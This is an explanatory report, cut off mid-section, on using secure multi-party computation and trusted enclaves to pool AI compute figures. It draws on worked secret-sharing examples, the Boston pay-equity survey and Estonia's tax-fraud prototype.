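# Secure multi-party computation and trusted enclaves for pooled AI compute statistics

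## What would be pooled, and who distrusts whom

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic protocols, and a trusted enclave is a kind of protected processor. Both can calculate a joint result from figures that their owners want to keep secret. In principle, a group of states or firms could use either to produce statistics on AI compute, meaning the chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips perform. The group could learn how much AI compute it has in total while each member kept its own figure secret. The idea is still theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places international proposals on compute at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and lists privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

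### Counting AI compute

The usual unit for the calculation in a training run is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate how many FLOP a model's training took. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 10^25 FLOP if they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training data), and then by six, because common designs need roughly six operations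 per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens also comes to about 10^25 FLOP.

These methods measure work performed, while a count of chips measures capacity, since chips can stand idle or serve customers instead of training new models. Anyone adding up figures from several owners must first decide which of the two they should all report.

### Why the parties want a joint figure and hide their own

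Compute attracts regulators because it is, in Ansari's terms, detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to track and control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things an international system could verify. The Board hopes that a common, trusted source of information about AI capacities would make an arms race less likely.

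Another reason to pool statistics is that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust that others are doing the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A state that holds back alone weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards that other states' systems create. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether the parties can check it. Some of the proposals that Ansari reviews include caps on FLOP, and nobody can check a cap on a group's joint compute without adding up the group's figures. Similarly, a developer considering slowing down would like to know how much computing its rivals are doing in total.

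A joint figure would not settle everything, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. Erben and colleagues also note that the link between a model's capability and the compute used in its first, main training phase has weakened as developers put more effort into later stages. A total that seemed safe two years ago may therefore not be safe now. Baker and colleagues have the same reservation about technical rules in general, since one can verify that a limit holds even if it was the wrong limit to choose.

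The reasons for secrecy are at least as clear. A competitor who knows how many chips a firm has set aside, and for how long, can use the multiplication above to estimate the size of the firm's next model. Few developers volunteer such details. Among developers of recent reasoning models, Erben and colleagues found that only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. A state's figure reveals something about its military capacity, and a breakdown by site would identify targets for sabotage or attack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is sharpest where basic information such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A state that had obtained chips in breach of another state's export controls would have one more reason to withhold its figures.

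Rival states distrust each other, as do rival firms, and each firm distrusts any foreign government that might get hold of its report.

### How firms report compute now

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this. The Commission publishes a list of such models but must respect trade secrets. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation. Under the annex in *AI Act Documents*, an online collection of the Act's texts, this must include the computational resources used to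 train a model (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers whose training runs passed a set amount of compute, and from cloud companies with clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025. In Ansari's reading, the order showed that compute reporting was administratively workable, though nobody had tested the accuracy of the reports against a firm with a motive to mislead. Britain relies on voluntary agreements, under which its AI Security Institute evaluates models before release.

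Ansari points out that all three approaches rely on self-reported figures. None of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check that a reported amount is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Even an honest firm has to decide how to count compute. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, would accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. It would also count a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models, although people use them as one product.

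Another gap matters more for pooling. The EU rules count operations model by model, and each provider reports only to the Commission. These reports do not give a firm's total compute, let alone a total across states that do not share a regulator.

### Three calculations on five figures

Suppose five contributors (states or firms that each supply a secret figure) measure their AI compute in an agreed unit. A has 620, B 180, C 90, D 70 and E 40. They have also agreed on a joint limit of 900. Three calculations could be useful to them.

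The total is the plain sum, 620 + 180 + 90 + 70 + 40 = 1,000. Everyone learns that number and can follow it from year to year.

A threshold check compares the sum with the limit and returns only yes or no. Here the limit is 900 and the check returns yes, so the contributors learn that the total exceeds 900 but not by how much.

An anomaly flag identifies a contributor whose figures conflict with another record, without revealing the figures. That record could be last year's report, the chip makers' sales records or data on the electricity supplied to the contributor's data centres. A simple rule would flag any report that differs from the other record by more than 25 per cent of that record. If D reports 70 but its electricity use implies 110, the gap of 40 exceeds the tolerance of 27.5, and the calculation returns only "D".

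A flag is a reason to ask questions but is not conclusive. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Sales records look more promising because one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But they don't cover smuggled chips.

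### The trusted secretariat

The obvious way to run any of these calculations without cryptography is for the five contributors to set up a secretariat. Each sends it a figure in confidence, and the staff work out the agreed result and announce only that.

This arrangement has several advantages. People can sort out messy figures. If E reports in chips while the others report in FLOP, somebody will notice and call E. The staff can ask C why its figure has halved since last year, send inspectors, or run a different calculation when the agreement changes. Diplomats are also familiar with this kind of arrangement. Several proposals for AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear non-proliferation rules.

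The problem is that the secretariat sees everything. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the recursive oversight problem. An overseer brought in to prevent misuse of information becomes "another, even more well informed entity" that could misuse it. An employee may pass A's 620 to a newspaper, or to B. An intelligence service may recruit that employee or break into the computers, and an office holding the compute figures of several rival powers would be well worth the effort. The secretariat also has to be located in some country, which can put pressure on it through court orders or quiet threats to the staff, and the other contributors might never find out.

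Trask and colleagues describe two further problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information is usually technically able to pass it on, and no later sanction can take it back. They explain the bundling problem with a driving licence. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but he also sees the name and address, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Similarly, to believe a bare 620 from A, the secretariat would want purchase contracts, site lists and power bills, and it would end up holding far more than five numbers.

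These weaknesses are tolerable where there is enough trust, and among close allies a secretariat may well be the best answer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it can be hard to find a third party that geopolitical rivals all trust. A secretariat is still the right baseline for the two technologies, which have to remove some of its weaknesses without giving up too much of what a competent office can do, such as noticing that E used the wrong unit.

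### A protocol or a machine in its place

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) replaces the secretariat with cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a result from secret inputs and learn nothing else. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) states the usual test, which compares the real protocol with an ideal world where the parties send their inputs to a trusted third party and receive the results. The protocol is secure if adversaries can obtain nothing from the real exchange of messages that they could not also have obtained in the ideal world. Cryptographers prove this by simulation. B knows its own 180 and the published total of 1,000. If a program given only those two numbers can produce a fake record of B's messages that no feasible test can tell from the real record, then B learned nothing new from the real messages. In many designs,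 the contributors do not communicate with each other. Each uses secret sharing to split its figure into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers run by named organisations. The servers calculate on the pieces without ever reassembling a single contributor's figure, but they must exchange a great many messages to do so.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, replaces the secretariat with a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data and code from the machine's operator. The contributors send their figures in encrypted form, the enclave decrypts them and does ordinary arithmetic, and only the result comes out. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a design for data markets that can use either technology, describes the raw values as inaccessible even to the host, which is whoever physically holds the machine. Before sending anything, contributors can check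 which code the enclave is running through attestation, a statement signed with a key rooted in the chip. They must still trust the company that made the chip and believe that the host cannot break the protection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board regards this kind of confidential computing as already usable for some forms of verification, but thinks it unlikely to withstand all state-level capabilities, which is a serious reservation if the contributors are states. Harack and colleagues suggest one way round it, a data centre that the parties verify together and that runs privacy-preserving computations, so that no single party is the host.

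### Who might cheat

Whether an MPC protocol is safe depends on what its participants, both contributors and servers, are prepared to do. A semi-honest participant follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, as a server operator would by running the right software but keeping a copy of every message. A malicious participant may depart from the protocol in any way to learn secrets or falsify the result, for instance by adding 200 to its piece of the sum. Participants collude when they secretly combine what they hold. If three servers each hold one piece of A's figure and all three pieces are needed to reveal it, the figure stays secret as long as at least one operator refuses to share its piece.

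A semi-honest model is reasonable for organisations that have reputations to lose and auditors to answer to, but it seems inadequate for intelligence services. Some protocols can withstand malicious participants, but they generally require more computation and messages.

Even those do not stop the crudest fraud, which is entering a false number. If A enters 500 instead of 620 and then follows every step correctly, the total comes out at 880, and the threshold check wrongly shows that the group is not over its limit. The same would happen in the ideal world that MPC imitates, because a perfectly trustworthy secretariat would add up the five numbers it was given without checking whether they were true.

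### Four questions to keep apart

The word "secure" can be too broad. The framework of Trask and colleagues separates several properties of an information flow, and four of them can be turned into questions about the compute example.

Trask and colleagues use the term "input privacy" for keeping an input secret. It is useful to specify from whom, because A's figure of 620 might be safe from B but not from a server operator, or safe from the operator but not from the maker of the chip.

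The contributors need assurance that the servers or the enclave added all five figures and compared the sum with 900, not with 1,100. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) see such output verification as a way to solve the problem of watching the watchers. An auditor could confirm that a test ran properly while learning only its result.

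Cryptography can show that a figure came from A, or that it lies within a permitted range, but it cannot show that the figure is true, for example that A owns 620 units' worth of chips. That requires outside evidence, perhaps a reading signed by a meter or an auditor. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking the compute that a party declares and checking that it has no undeclared compute. The second check is needed because A could report one data centre accurately and leave out another.

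The published answer can reveal private information even if the calculation is secret and correct and the figures fed into it are true. If the check returns "yes" at 900, A can subtract its own 620 and learn that the other four hold more than 280 between them. If somebody reruns the check with limits of 950 and 1,000 and gets a yes and then a no, everyone learns that the total is above 950 and no higher than 1,000, which is most of what the yes-or-no answer was supposed to hide. Controlling which questions anyone may put to the data therefore matters as much as protecting the data. Trask and colleagues treat this control as a separate property, called flow governance. Bluemke and colleagues observe that MPC has a practical advantage here because several parties can share the control, so that no server can run an extra check unless the others take part.

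## Pay statistics in Boston: adding secret figures, and what a total reveals

Employers in Greater Boston have used MPC since 2015 to add up their payrolls and measure pay gaps without revealing their individual payrolls. The system does little more than add, so it is a close real-world counterpart to totalling AI compute in the five-contributor example. The employers had far less to fear from each other than rival states would, but the project still nearly failed for lack of someone to hold the data.

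### A survey without a secretariat

In 2013 the mayor of Boston set up a task force on women in the workforce, which led to the Boston Women's Workforce Council a year later. The Council asked employers to sign the 100% Talent Compact, a pledge that included contributing pay data to a joint measurement. Many supported the idea, but the data collection stalled. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study for the Open Data Institute, traces the delay to legal and commercial risk. Employers worried about the consequences if their payroll data leaked, and the organisations the Council approached to hold the data did not want the liability. So Boston could not find a trusted secretariat, even though everyone involved was subject to the same courts and wanted the same statistic.

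Boston University (BU), which already worked with the city, proposed MPC instead. The project took two years to go from idea to first use, much of it spent explaining the method to employers and building a tool that a personnel department could operate with a web browser and a spreadsheet.

### Additive secret sharing

The underlying method is additive secret sharing. Suppose the five contributors use three servers, each run by a different organisation. All arithmetic is modulo 10,007, which means adding or subtracting 10,007 until each result is between 0 and 10,006, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12.

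To share its 620, A draws two random numbers from that range, say 4,113 and 7,902. It calculates a third by subtracting both from 620, which gives −11,395, and then adding 10,007 twice to get 8,619. A sends one of these three numbers, called shares, to each server. Anyone who held all three could add them to get 20,634, then subtract 10,007 twice to recover 620.

The other contributors do the same with fresh random numbers, and each server adds up the column of shares it has received.

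| Contributor | Secret figure | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | 4,113 | 7,902 | 8,619 |
| B | 180 | 9,250 | 3,318 | 7,626 |
| C | 90 | 1,507 | 6,044 | 2,546 |
| D | 70 | 5,821 | 977 | 3,279 |
| E | 40 | 2,936 | 8,465 | 8,653 |
| Sum modulo 10,007 | 1,000 | 3,613 | 6,692 | 702 |

The servers publish only their column sums. These add up to 11,007, which is 1,000 modulo 10,007, the correct total. The method works because adding a table by rows or by columns gives the same grand total. Adding along a row would reveal a contributor's figure, but no server ever has a complete row.

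Suppose the operators of servers 1 and 2 collude and compare what A sent them. They have 4,113 and 7,902 but lack the third share. If that share is 8,619, A's figure is 620. If it is 8,179, A's figure is 180, and if it is 6,992, A's figure is 9,000. Every figure from 0 to 10,006 fits exactly one possible third share, and A was equally likely to send these two numbers whatever its figure was, so the operators know no more about A than before. The same is true of any other pair of servers, because it doesn't matter which of the three shares A calculated last. Faster computers would not help the operators, because there is no code to break. When server 3 publishes its 702, they learn only the total of the five figures, which everyone else learns too.

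Addition takes very little computation under this scheme. Each server makes four additions and publishes one number, and the servers need not exchange any messages before that. With a thousand contributors, each server would make 999 additions, which any laptop can do in an instant. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers takes much more work because the servers have to communicate during the calculation. Even for sums, the modulus must be larger than any total that could occur. If the five contributors' total grew to 10,500, the servers would report 493, the remainder after dividing by the modulus of 10,007.

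### Boston's version, with one server and one key

Boston did not have three organisations that could each keep a server running, and the Council lacked the staff to set up even one. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, considered letting BU run a server on the Council's behalf, but rejected this because it would have placed too much trust in the university. They settled on a two-party design in which BU's Hariri Institute, a computing research centre, runs the only server and the Council holds a decryption key.

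The Council starts a session by creating a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which only the Council can use to decrypt. An employer types its figures into a web page. For each figure, the employer's browser picks a random number as a mask and adds it to the figure. It then sends BU the masked figure and a copy of the mask encrypted with the Council's public key. If A were a Boston employer and drew the mask 4,113, BU would hold 4,733 and an encrypted 4,113 that it could not read.

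When the session closes, BU adds up the masked figures and gives the Council the sum along with all the encrypted masks. The Council decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts their total from BU's sum, which leaves the true total. This is additive sharing with two shares, the masked figure and the mask. Real submissions are tables, so the software repeats the procedure for every cell.

The design assumes semi-honest participants and no collusion. If BU passed the individual masked figures to the Council, the Council could unmask every payroll. Lapets and colleagues thought this unlikely because both organisations wanted the study to succeed and would have risked legal claims by breaking the rules. Some employers still insisted on non-disclosure agreements for data that was meaningless to whoever received it. The BU team suggested that a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties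 would protect employers better. It had also rejected an existing survey service with three servers outside the United States, partly because employers might not know what remedy they had if the operators colluded.

That legal backing is hard to reproduce among states. Rival powers have no common court that could fine two server operators for sharing their data with each other, so they would have to choose operators with strong reasons not to collude.

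The system has other weak points that matter little for payrolls but would matter to an intelligence service. BU's server delivers the web page into which employers type their raw figures, and a dishonest operator could alter the page to send them unmasked. Outsiders can inspect the published source code, but they can't easily tell whether the server sends everyone that code. BU's database also contains both the masked figures and the encrypted masks. Someone who copied the database and later broke the encryption, which in the 2016 version was RSA with 1,024-bit keys, could read every submission. Shares spread over three servers with separate storage avoid that risk unless someone copies all three. Neither scheme, as described so far, would detect a server that announced a wrong sum.

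### Mistakes that nobody can see

In Boston nobody sees the individual entries, so nobody can query an implausible one, such as an average salary of $8 million, as a clerk could in an ordinary survey. A single bad entry can ruin the total. Lapets and colleagues list human error among the practical difficulties of the first two rounds, along with incompatible browsers and operating systems. To catch mistakes before the figures are masked, the web page highlights entries that look wrong as the employer types. An employer that notices an error later can submit a replacement during the session, which lasts two weeks on average, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues. They also found that the computing required few resources compared with the time spent engaging with participants.

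*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes an error in a related project. In March 2018 nine companies used a modified version of the platform to add up their spending with local minority-owned businesses. The software accepted numbers up to 2^32 − 1, or about 4.29 billion, and one company had a larger one. The team saved the session by using a more general MPC program to convert every submission to a larger modulus, 2^40, without opening any of them. In the process it learned that one company's figure exceeded 4.29 billion, which was harmless because the company's public earnings reports implied as much.

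Five states adding up their compute could make the same kind of mistake. A check in the browser can reject a negative number or one with too many digits, but if E entered its chip count in a field meant for another unit, the check would probably miss the error as long as the number looked plausible.

### What the Council published

Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* reports that the pilot run ended in June 2015. About 40 employers took part in that first collection and about 70 in the second, in 2016. The first report covered 112,600 employees and found women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. In 2017 the Council had data from 114 employers on 166,705 employees, roughly 16 per cent of the area's workforce.

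In the next round, covered by the Boston Women's Workforce Council's 2019 report, employers reported gender, race, length of service, annual pay and cash bonuses, using the job categories of a standard federal form. The Council could calculate average pay from sums alone, by dividing total pay by the number of employees. The 57,037 men in the 2019 data earned $6.2 billion, just under $109,000 each, and about 79,400 women earned $6 billion, or some $76,000 each. Women therefore earned 70 cents for every dollar men earned. The Council also published averages by race and by job category, but no figure for any single employer.

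The gap was the same in the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021). Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that it then narrowed to 21 cents in 2023 and 12 cents in 2025, when 101 organisations supplied records on 125,000 employees. Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* describes the technology's use beyond its first client, in a workforce report for the state of Massachusetts under a pay transparency law.

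A decade of use is good evidence that organisations without cryptographers can run private sums routinely. The statistics are harder to interpret. In 2019 the Council warned against comparing rounds, because the number of employees and the mix of jobs had changed, which it thought could explain why the pay gap was wider than in 2017. An analyst with access to the payrolls could have checked this by recalculating both years for the employers that took part in both. The Boston analysts have only the totals that were programmed in before the session began.

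A compute group would face the same problem if a sixth contributor joined and the total rose from 1,000 to 1,200. The members would want to know how much of the increase came from growth among the original five. But a new total for those five would reveal the newcomer's exact figure, since anyone could subtract that total from 1,200.

### What a total gives away

MPC does not prevent that subtraction. The subtraction is an example of output leakage, which is what others can infer about a secret input from a correct, published result.

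When the five contributors publish their total of 1,000, B subtracts its own 180 and learns that the other four have 820 between them. Since no figure can be negative, A has at most 820. If B also knows from other sources that C, D and E together have between 150 and 250, it can work out that A has between 570 and 670. If B, C, D and E combine their figures, they get 380 and know that A has exactly 620. With only two contributors, neither figure stays secret, because each contributor can subtract its own from the total to find the other's.

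The Boston software calculates a result only after at least five contributors have submitted data. Lapets and colleagues chose that minimum without measuring how much leakage it allowed. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) measured this leakage for average salaries. An average reveals the same information as a sum when everyone knows the number of contributors.

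They divide the contributors into attackers, who pool what they know; a target, whose figure the attackers want; and spectators, who are everyone else. They treat each figure as a draw from a known probability distribution and measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Losing one bit is like learning which half of a list of equally likely values contains the answer. The leakage is the difference in the entropy of the target's figure before and after the attackers see the result.

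It turns out that an attacker gains nothing by entering a clever false number, since it has to subtract whatever it entered. Only the spectators protect the target. If all figures come independently from the same normal distribution (the bell curve) and there is one target and n spectators, the loss is

½ log₂((n + 1) / n) bits.

With one spectator, the loss is 0.5 bits, which means the attacker's margin of error about the target shrinks by 29 per cent. The loss falls to 0.21 bits (13 per cent) with three spectators, 0.13 bits (9 per cent) with five and 0.03 bits (2 per cent) with 24.

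Baccarini and colleagues repeated the analysis for three other distributions, including the log-normal, which has a long upper tail and which economists often use for salaries. With a log-normal fitted to real salary data, they found that five spectators keep the loss below 5 per cent of the initial entropy and 24 keep it to 1 per cent. The other distributions gave much the same results when the initial uncertainty was similar. Counting the target, they recommend at least 6 contributors who are not colluding with the attacker for the 5 per cent limit, or 25 for the 1 per cent limit.

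The percentages depend on the unit of measurement, because the entropy of continuous quantities such as these does. The same loss of 0.13 bits is about 4 per cent of the initial entropy in one unit and about 1 per cent in a unit a thousand times smaller. The loss in bits does not change with the unit, so it is the safer number to carry over to other uses.

With a threshold check, unlike a sum, the attacker's own entry affects what leaks. *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) presents software that searches for the most revealing entries. Applied to a comparison of two people's wealth, the software found a strategy close to binary search, which halves the remaining range with each answer. Thirty-two answers are enough to find a 32-bit number exactly. In the compute example, B could enter a different false figure on each run against the limit of 900. If the answer was no for 80 and yes for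 81, B would learn that the others have 820 in total. If B knew at first only that the others were within the limit, it would need about ten runs. Allowing only one run per year, with no repeats, would prevent this.

### Repeated totals

A statistic is more useful when it is published regularly, but each release adds to what the others revealed. Baccarini and colleagues modelled two calculations close together in time, assuming that anyone who took part in both entered the same figure.

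The risk is greatest when a target takes part only in the first calculation and all the spectators return for the second, because the difference between the two sums is then the target's exact figure. If E left the compute group and the remaining four published a new total of 960, everybody would know that E had 40. A participant who leaves is still exposed, since later totals can still reveal information about a figure that went into an earlier one.

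A target that takes part both times is instead safest if the same spectators return, because the attacker learns nothing new from an identical sum. If most of the spectators are different, the attacker gets two nearly independent readings of the target's figure. A designer who doesn't know which contributors will come back therefore gives the best protection with an overlap of half the spectators.

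With ten spectators, half of whom return, the target loses 31.3 per cent as much information in the second calculation as in the first, whether or not it returns. If 60 per cent of spectators return, the figure is 52.3 per cent for a target that drops out and 23.5 per cent for one that stays. If 40 per cent return, it is 18.0 per cent for a target that drops out and 40.1 per cent for one that stays. Staying within the 5 per cent limit across the range from 40 to 60 per cent requires 7 spectators instead of 5, and staying within the 1 per cent limit requires 33 instead of 24.

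Boston collects data every two years from a changing group of employers, and many of the figures also change in that time. Under the model, calculations no longer count as repeats once their inputs have changed significantly. A group of states cannot replace half its members between reports. It would do better to keep its membership fixed and, if anyone joins or leaves, to wait until the other members' figures have changed substantially before reporting again.

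However, a change in the total can reveal how much one participant has added. Suppose the total rises from 1,000 to 1,150 in one quarter, and satellite images show that only A has opened a large data centre. Everyone can then estimate A's expansion at about 150. Annual totals would make that inference harder than quarterly ones, but would also delay the warning if somebody is building up.

### When one contributor dwarfs the rest

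The formula for salaries assumes that all contributors' figures come from the same distribution. This assumption doesn't hold for AI compute, because a few countries and a few firms hold most of it. The formula can be adapted to unequal contributors. If the attacker B is equally unsure about the target A and the spectators C, D and E, the total shrinks B's margin of error about A by 13 per cent, as before. If B is five times as unsure about A as about each of the others, the margin shrinks by 67 per cent. A minimum of five or six contributors may therefore be adequate for salaries but do very little to protect the biggest holder of chips.

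Statistical offices have long faced this problem in business surveys, where one factory may account for most of an industry's output in a region. They use dominance rules to decide which totals to withhold. One type of rule sets a limit on the share of the largest contributors. In the example, A has 62 per cent of the total, and A and B together have 80 per cent. The total would be withheld under a 60 per cent limit on the largest contributor, but published under an 85 per cent limit on the two largest combined.

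Another type, the p-per-cent rule, is based on how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contributor's figure. B's simplest estimate of A's figure is 820, which is 200, or 32 per cent, above the true 620. If the office requires an error of at least 10 per cent, it can publish the total.

Suppose the same total of 1,000 comes from two large powers and three small ones: A 620, B 320, C 30, D 20 and E 10. B can subtract its own 320 and estimate A at 680, which is less than 10 per cent too high. A can estimate B at 380, which is about 19 per cent too high. The office would withhold this total, even though it still has five contributors and would pass a simple minimum like Boston's. Adding a dozen more states with tiny amounts of compute would hardly help. B could get closer still by also subtracting outside estimates of what the small contributors have.

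The same concern applies to any statistic with few contributors and uneven figures. The spending study had only nine companies, a small group compared with the pay survey. SCRAM, a platform developed at MIT, pooled losses from cyberattacks among a handful of firms. One severe attack can cost more than all the other incidents together, so a participant that knew which firm had suffered it could subtract its own loss from the total to get a fair estimate of that firm's loss.

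Breaking a total into categories has a similar effect. In Boston's 2019 data, the two smallest racial groups made up 0.2 and 0.1 per cent of employees. The smaller group had about 140 people across 123 employers. The rule of five applies to the number of employers in the session, but a single cell of a table may draw on far fewer employers. A breakdown of AI compute by region or type of chip could likewise put one contributor in a cell with very few others.

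A statistical office can easily apply a dominance rule because its staff can see the individual figures. Nobody can see them in an MPC system, so the servers would have to test the rule on the hidden shares before releasing anything, which takes comparisons as well as additions. If the servers then withhold the total, everyone learns that one or two members dominate the group, though with AI compute they probably knew that already. The group must also avoid publishing other totals that reveal the withheld one. For example, if it withholds one region's figure but publishes the world total and the figures for every other region, anyone can calculate the missing figure by subtraction.

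Adding random noise to the result, called differential privacy in its rigorous form, can weaken such inferences, but enough noise to obscure a contributor of 620 would make a total of 1,000 too inaccurate for most purposes. The group could instead round its total to the nearest 500 or publish it only once a year. Even B would then have a poor estimate of A's figure, but a limit of 900 would be hard to monitor.

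## Tax-fraud detection in Estonia: threshold checks and anomaly flags on secret records

A threshold check or an anomaly flag reveals less than a published total, but the servers must compare secret numbers to produce one, and they cannot do that by adding up shares. In 2014 Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, built a prototype that made such comparisons for a national tax system. It checked companies' declared sales and purchases against each other and named the suspicious companies without showing anyone the invoices. The tax authority studied the prototype and then went ahead with an ordinary database.

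### A database of business secrets

Companies pay value-added tax (VAT) on the difference between the price of what they sell and the cost of what they bought to make it. A company can underpay by hiding sales or claim a refund by inventing purchases. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets et al., 2015) reports that the Board put the loss at more than €220 million a year and suspected about 9,700 of the country's 72,000 registered taxpayers.

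In 2013 the government proposed that companies report their invoices with every partner they did more than €1,000 of business with in a month. The Board could then match the two sides of each deal. Cybernetica's *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* gives the example of a seller that declares €10,000 of sales to a customer that declares €20,000 of purchases from it, so at least one of the declarations is wrong.

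Business groups objected to the extra work and to what they called a "super database". Hundreds of officials joined or left the Board every year, and any of them could copy the list of everyone's customers and suppliers and take it to a job in the private sector. Parliament passed the law in December 2013, but President Toomas Hendrik Ilves refused to sign it because he thought an unproven hope of collecting more tax did not justify a database containing "almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

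Cybernetica was already designing the Board's system when the veto halted the work. With the Board's agreement, it used a European research grant to test whether Sharemind, its MPC platform, could meet the privacy objection. Cybernetica's own staff wrote the accounts of the trial, including the parts that report the Board's opinion of it.

### Three servers and three rules

Sharemind can run many different calculations. Bogdanov designed it so that specialists with no training in cryptography could use it (*Sharemind*, 2013). Programmers write in a language that separates public values from private ones, and a private value stays hidden unless the program contains an explicit command to publish it.

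In the proposed arrangement, each company's software would split every figure into three shares and send one to each of three servers. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues suggested that the Tax Board, the Estonian Traders Association and a registry agency under the Ministry of Justice operate the servers. The Board had a legal duty of secrecy, and the Association's members owned the data. Only the Board would receive the result, a list of risky companies. It could then demand those companies' detailed records, and nobody would see the other companies' invoices.

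The choice of operators matters more here than for a plain sum, where any two of three servers learn nothing by comparing their shares of a contributor's figure. Sharemind's guarantees assume that no two operators collude. *Turvalist ühisarvutust kasutava käibemaksudeklaratsioonide riskianalüüsi süsteemi prototüüp* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2014), an Estonian technical report on the prototype, states that an attacker who controlled two servers during a calculation could see some of the data. Two of the three suggested operators were state bodies, which a company could accept if it distrusted only the tax officials but not if it distrusted the government as a whole. The protocols also assumed semi-honest operators, so they offered no direct protection against a server that deviated from the protocol.

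The prototype applied three rules. The first marked a buyer that declared more in total purchases from a seller than the seller declared in sales to that buyer. The second marked a company whose listed invoices covered less than 30 per cent of the sales on its main tax form. The third marked any company that traded with a marked company.

Cybernetica made up these rules, because the Board keeps its real ones confidential, and also generated the test data. The trial could therefore show whether Sharemind can apply such rules to a country's invoices, and how fast, but not whether it would catch fraud.

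### Multiplying hidden numbers

All three rules rely on comparisons, which the servers build out of multiplications. Suppose two secret numbers, x = 6 and y = 7, are each split into three shares that add up to the number modulo 101, and each of three servers holds one share of x and one share of y. If each server multiplied its two shares together, the three results would usually not add up to 42, the correct product. To get 42, every share of x has to be multiplied by every share of y, which gives nine terms. In six of these terms, the two shares are held by different servers, and the servers cannot swap shares because that would reveal x and y.

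The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the calculation starts, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. No server knows any of the three numbers. In this example, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8.

| | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 50 | 30 | 27 |
| y | 7 | 12 | 80 | 16 |
| a | 2 | 45 | 9 | 49 |
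| b | 4 | 71 | 20 | 14 |
| c = ab | 8 | 33 | 60 | 16 |
| x − a | 4 | 5 | 21 | 79 |
| y − b | 3 | 42 | 60 | 2 |
| xy | 42 | 60 | 66 | 17 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends both results to the others. Everyone now knows that x − a is 4 and y − b is 3. This gives nothing away, because a could be any number from 0 to 100, and so could x. The product follows from an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the brackets:

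xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42.

The servers know the 4 and the 3, so each can compute its part of this sum from its own shares of a, b and c. Server 1 calculates 33 + 4 × 71 + 3 × 45, adds the final 12 on behalf of all three, and gets 464, which is 60 modulo 101. The other two get 66 and 17. The three shares add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101, but each server keeps its share secret and uses it in the next step.

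The servers must never use a triple twice. If they subtracted the same a from two different secrets, anyone could compare the results and find the difference between the secrets. A long calculation therefore needs many triples, which an outside dealer or the servers can prepare before the contributors send any figures. The three-server version of Sharemind has its own multiplication protocol, but the two-server version in *A Comprehensive Protocol Suite for Secure Two-Party Computation* uses Beaver triples.

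### From multiplication to comparison

To compare the five contributors' total of 1,000 with their limit of 900, the servers work with the two numbers in binary.

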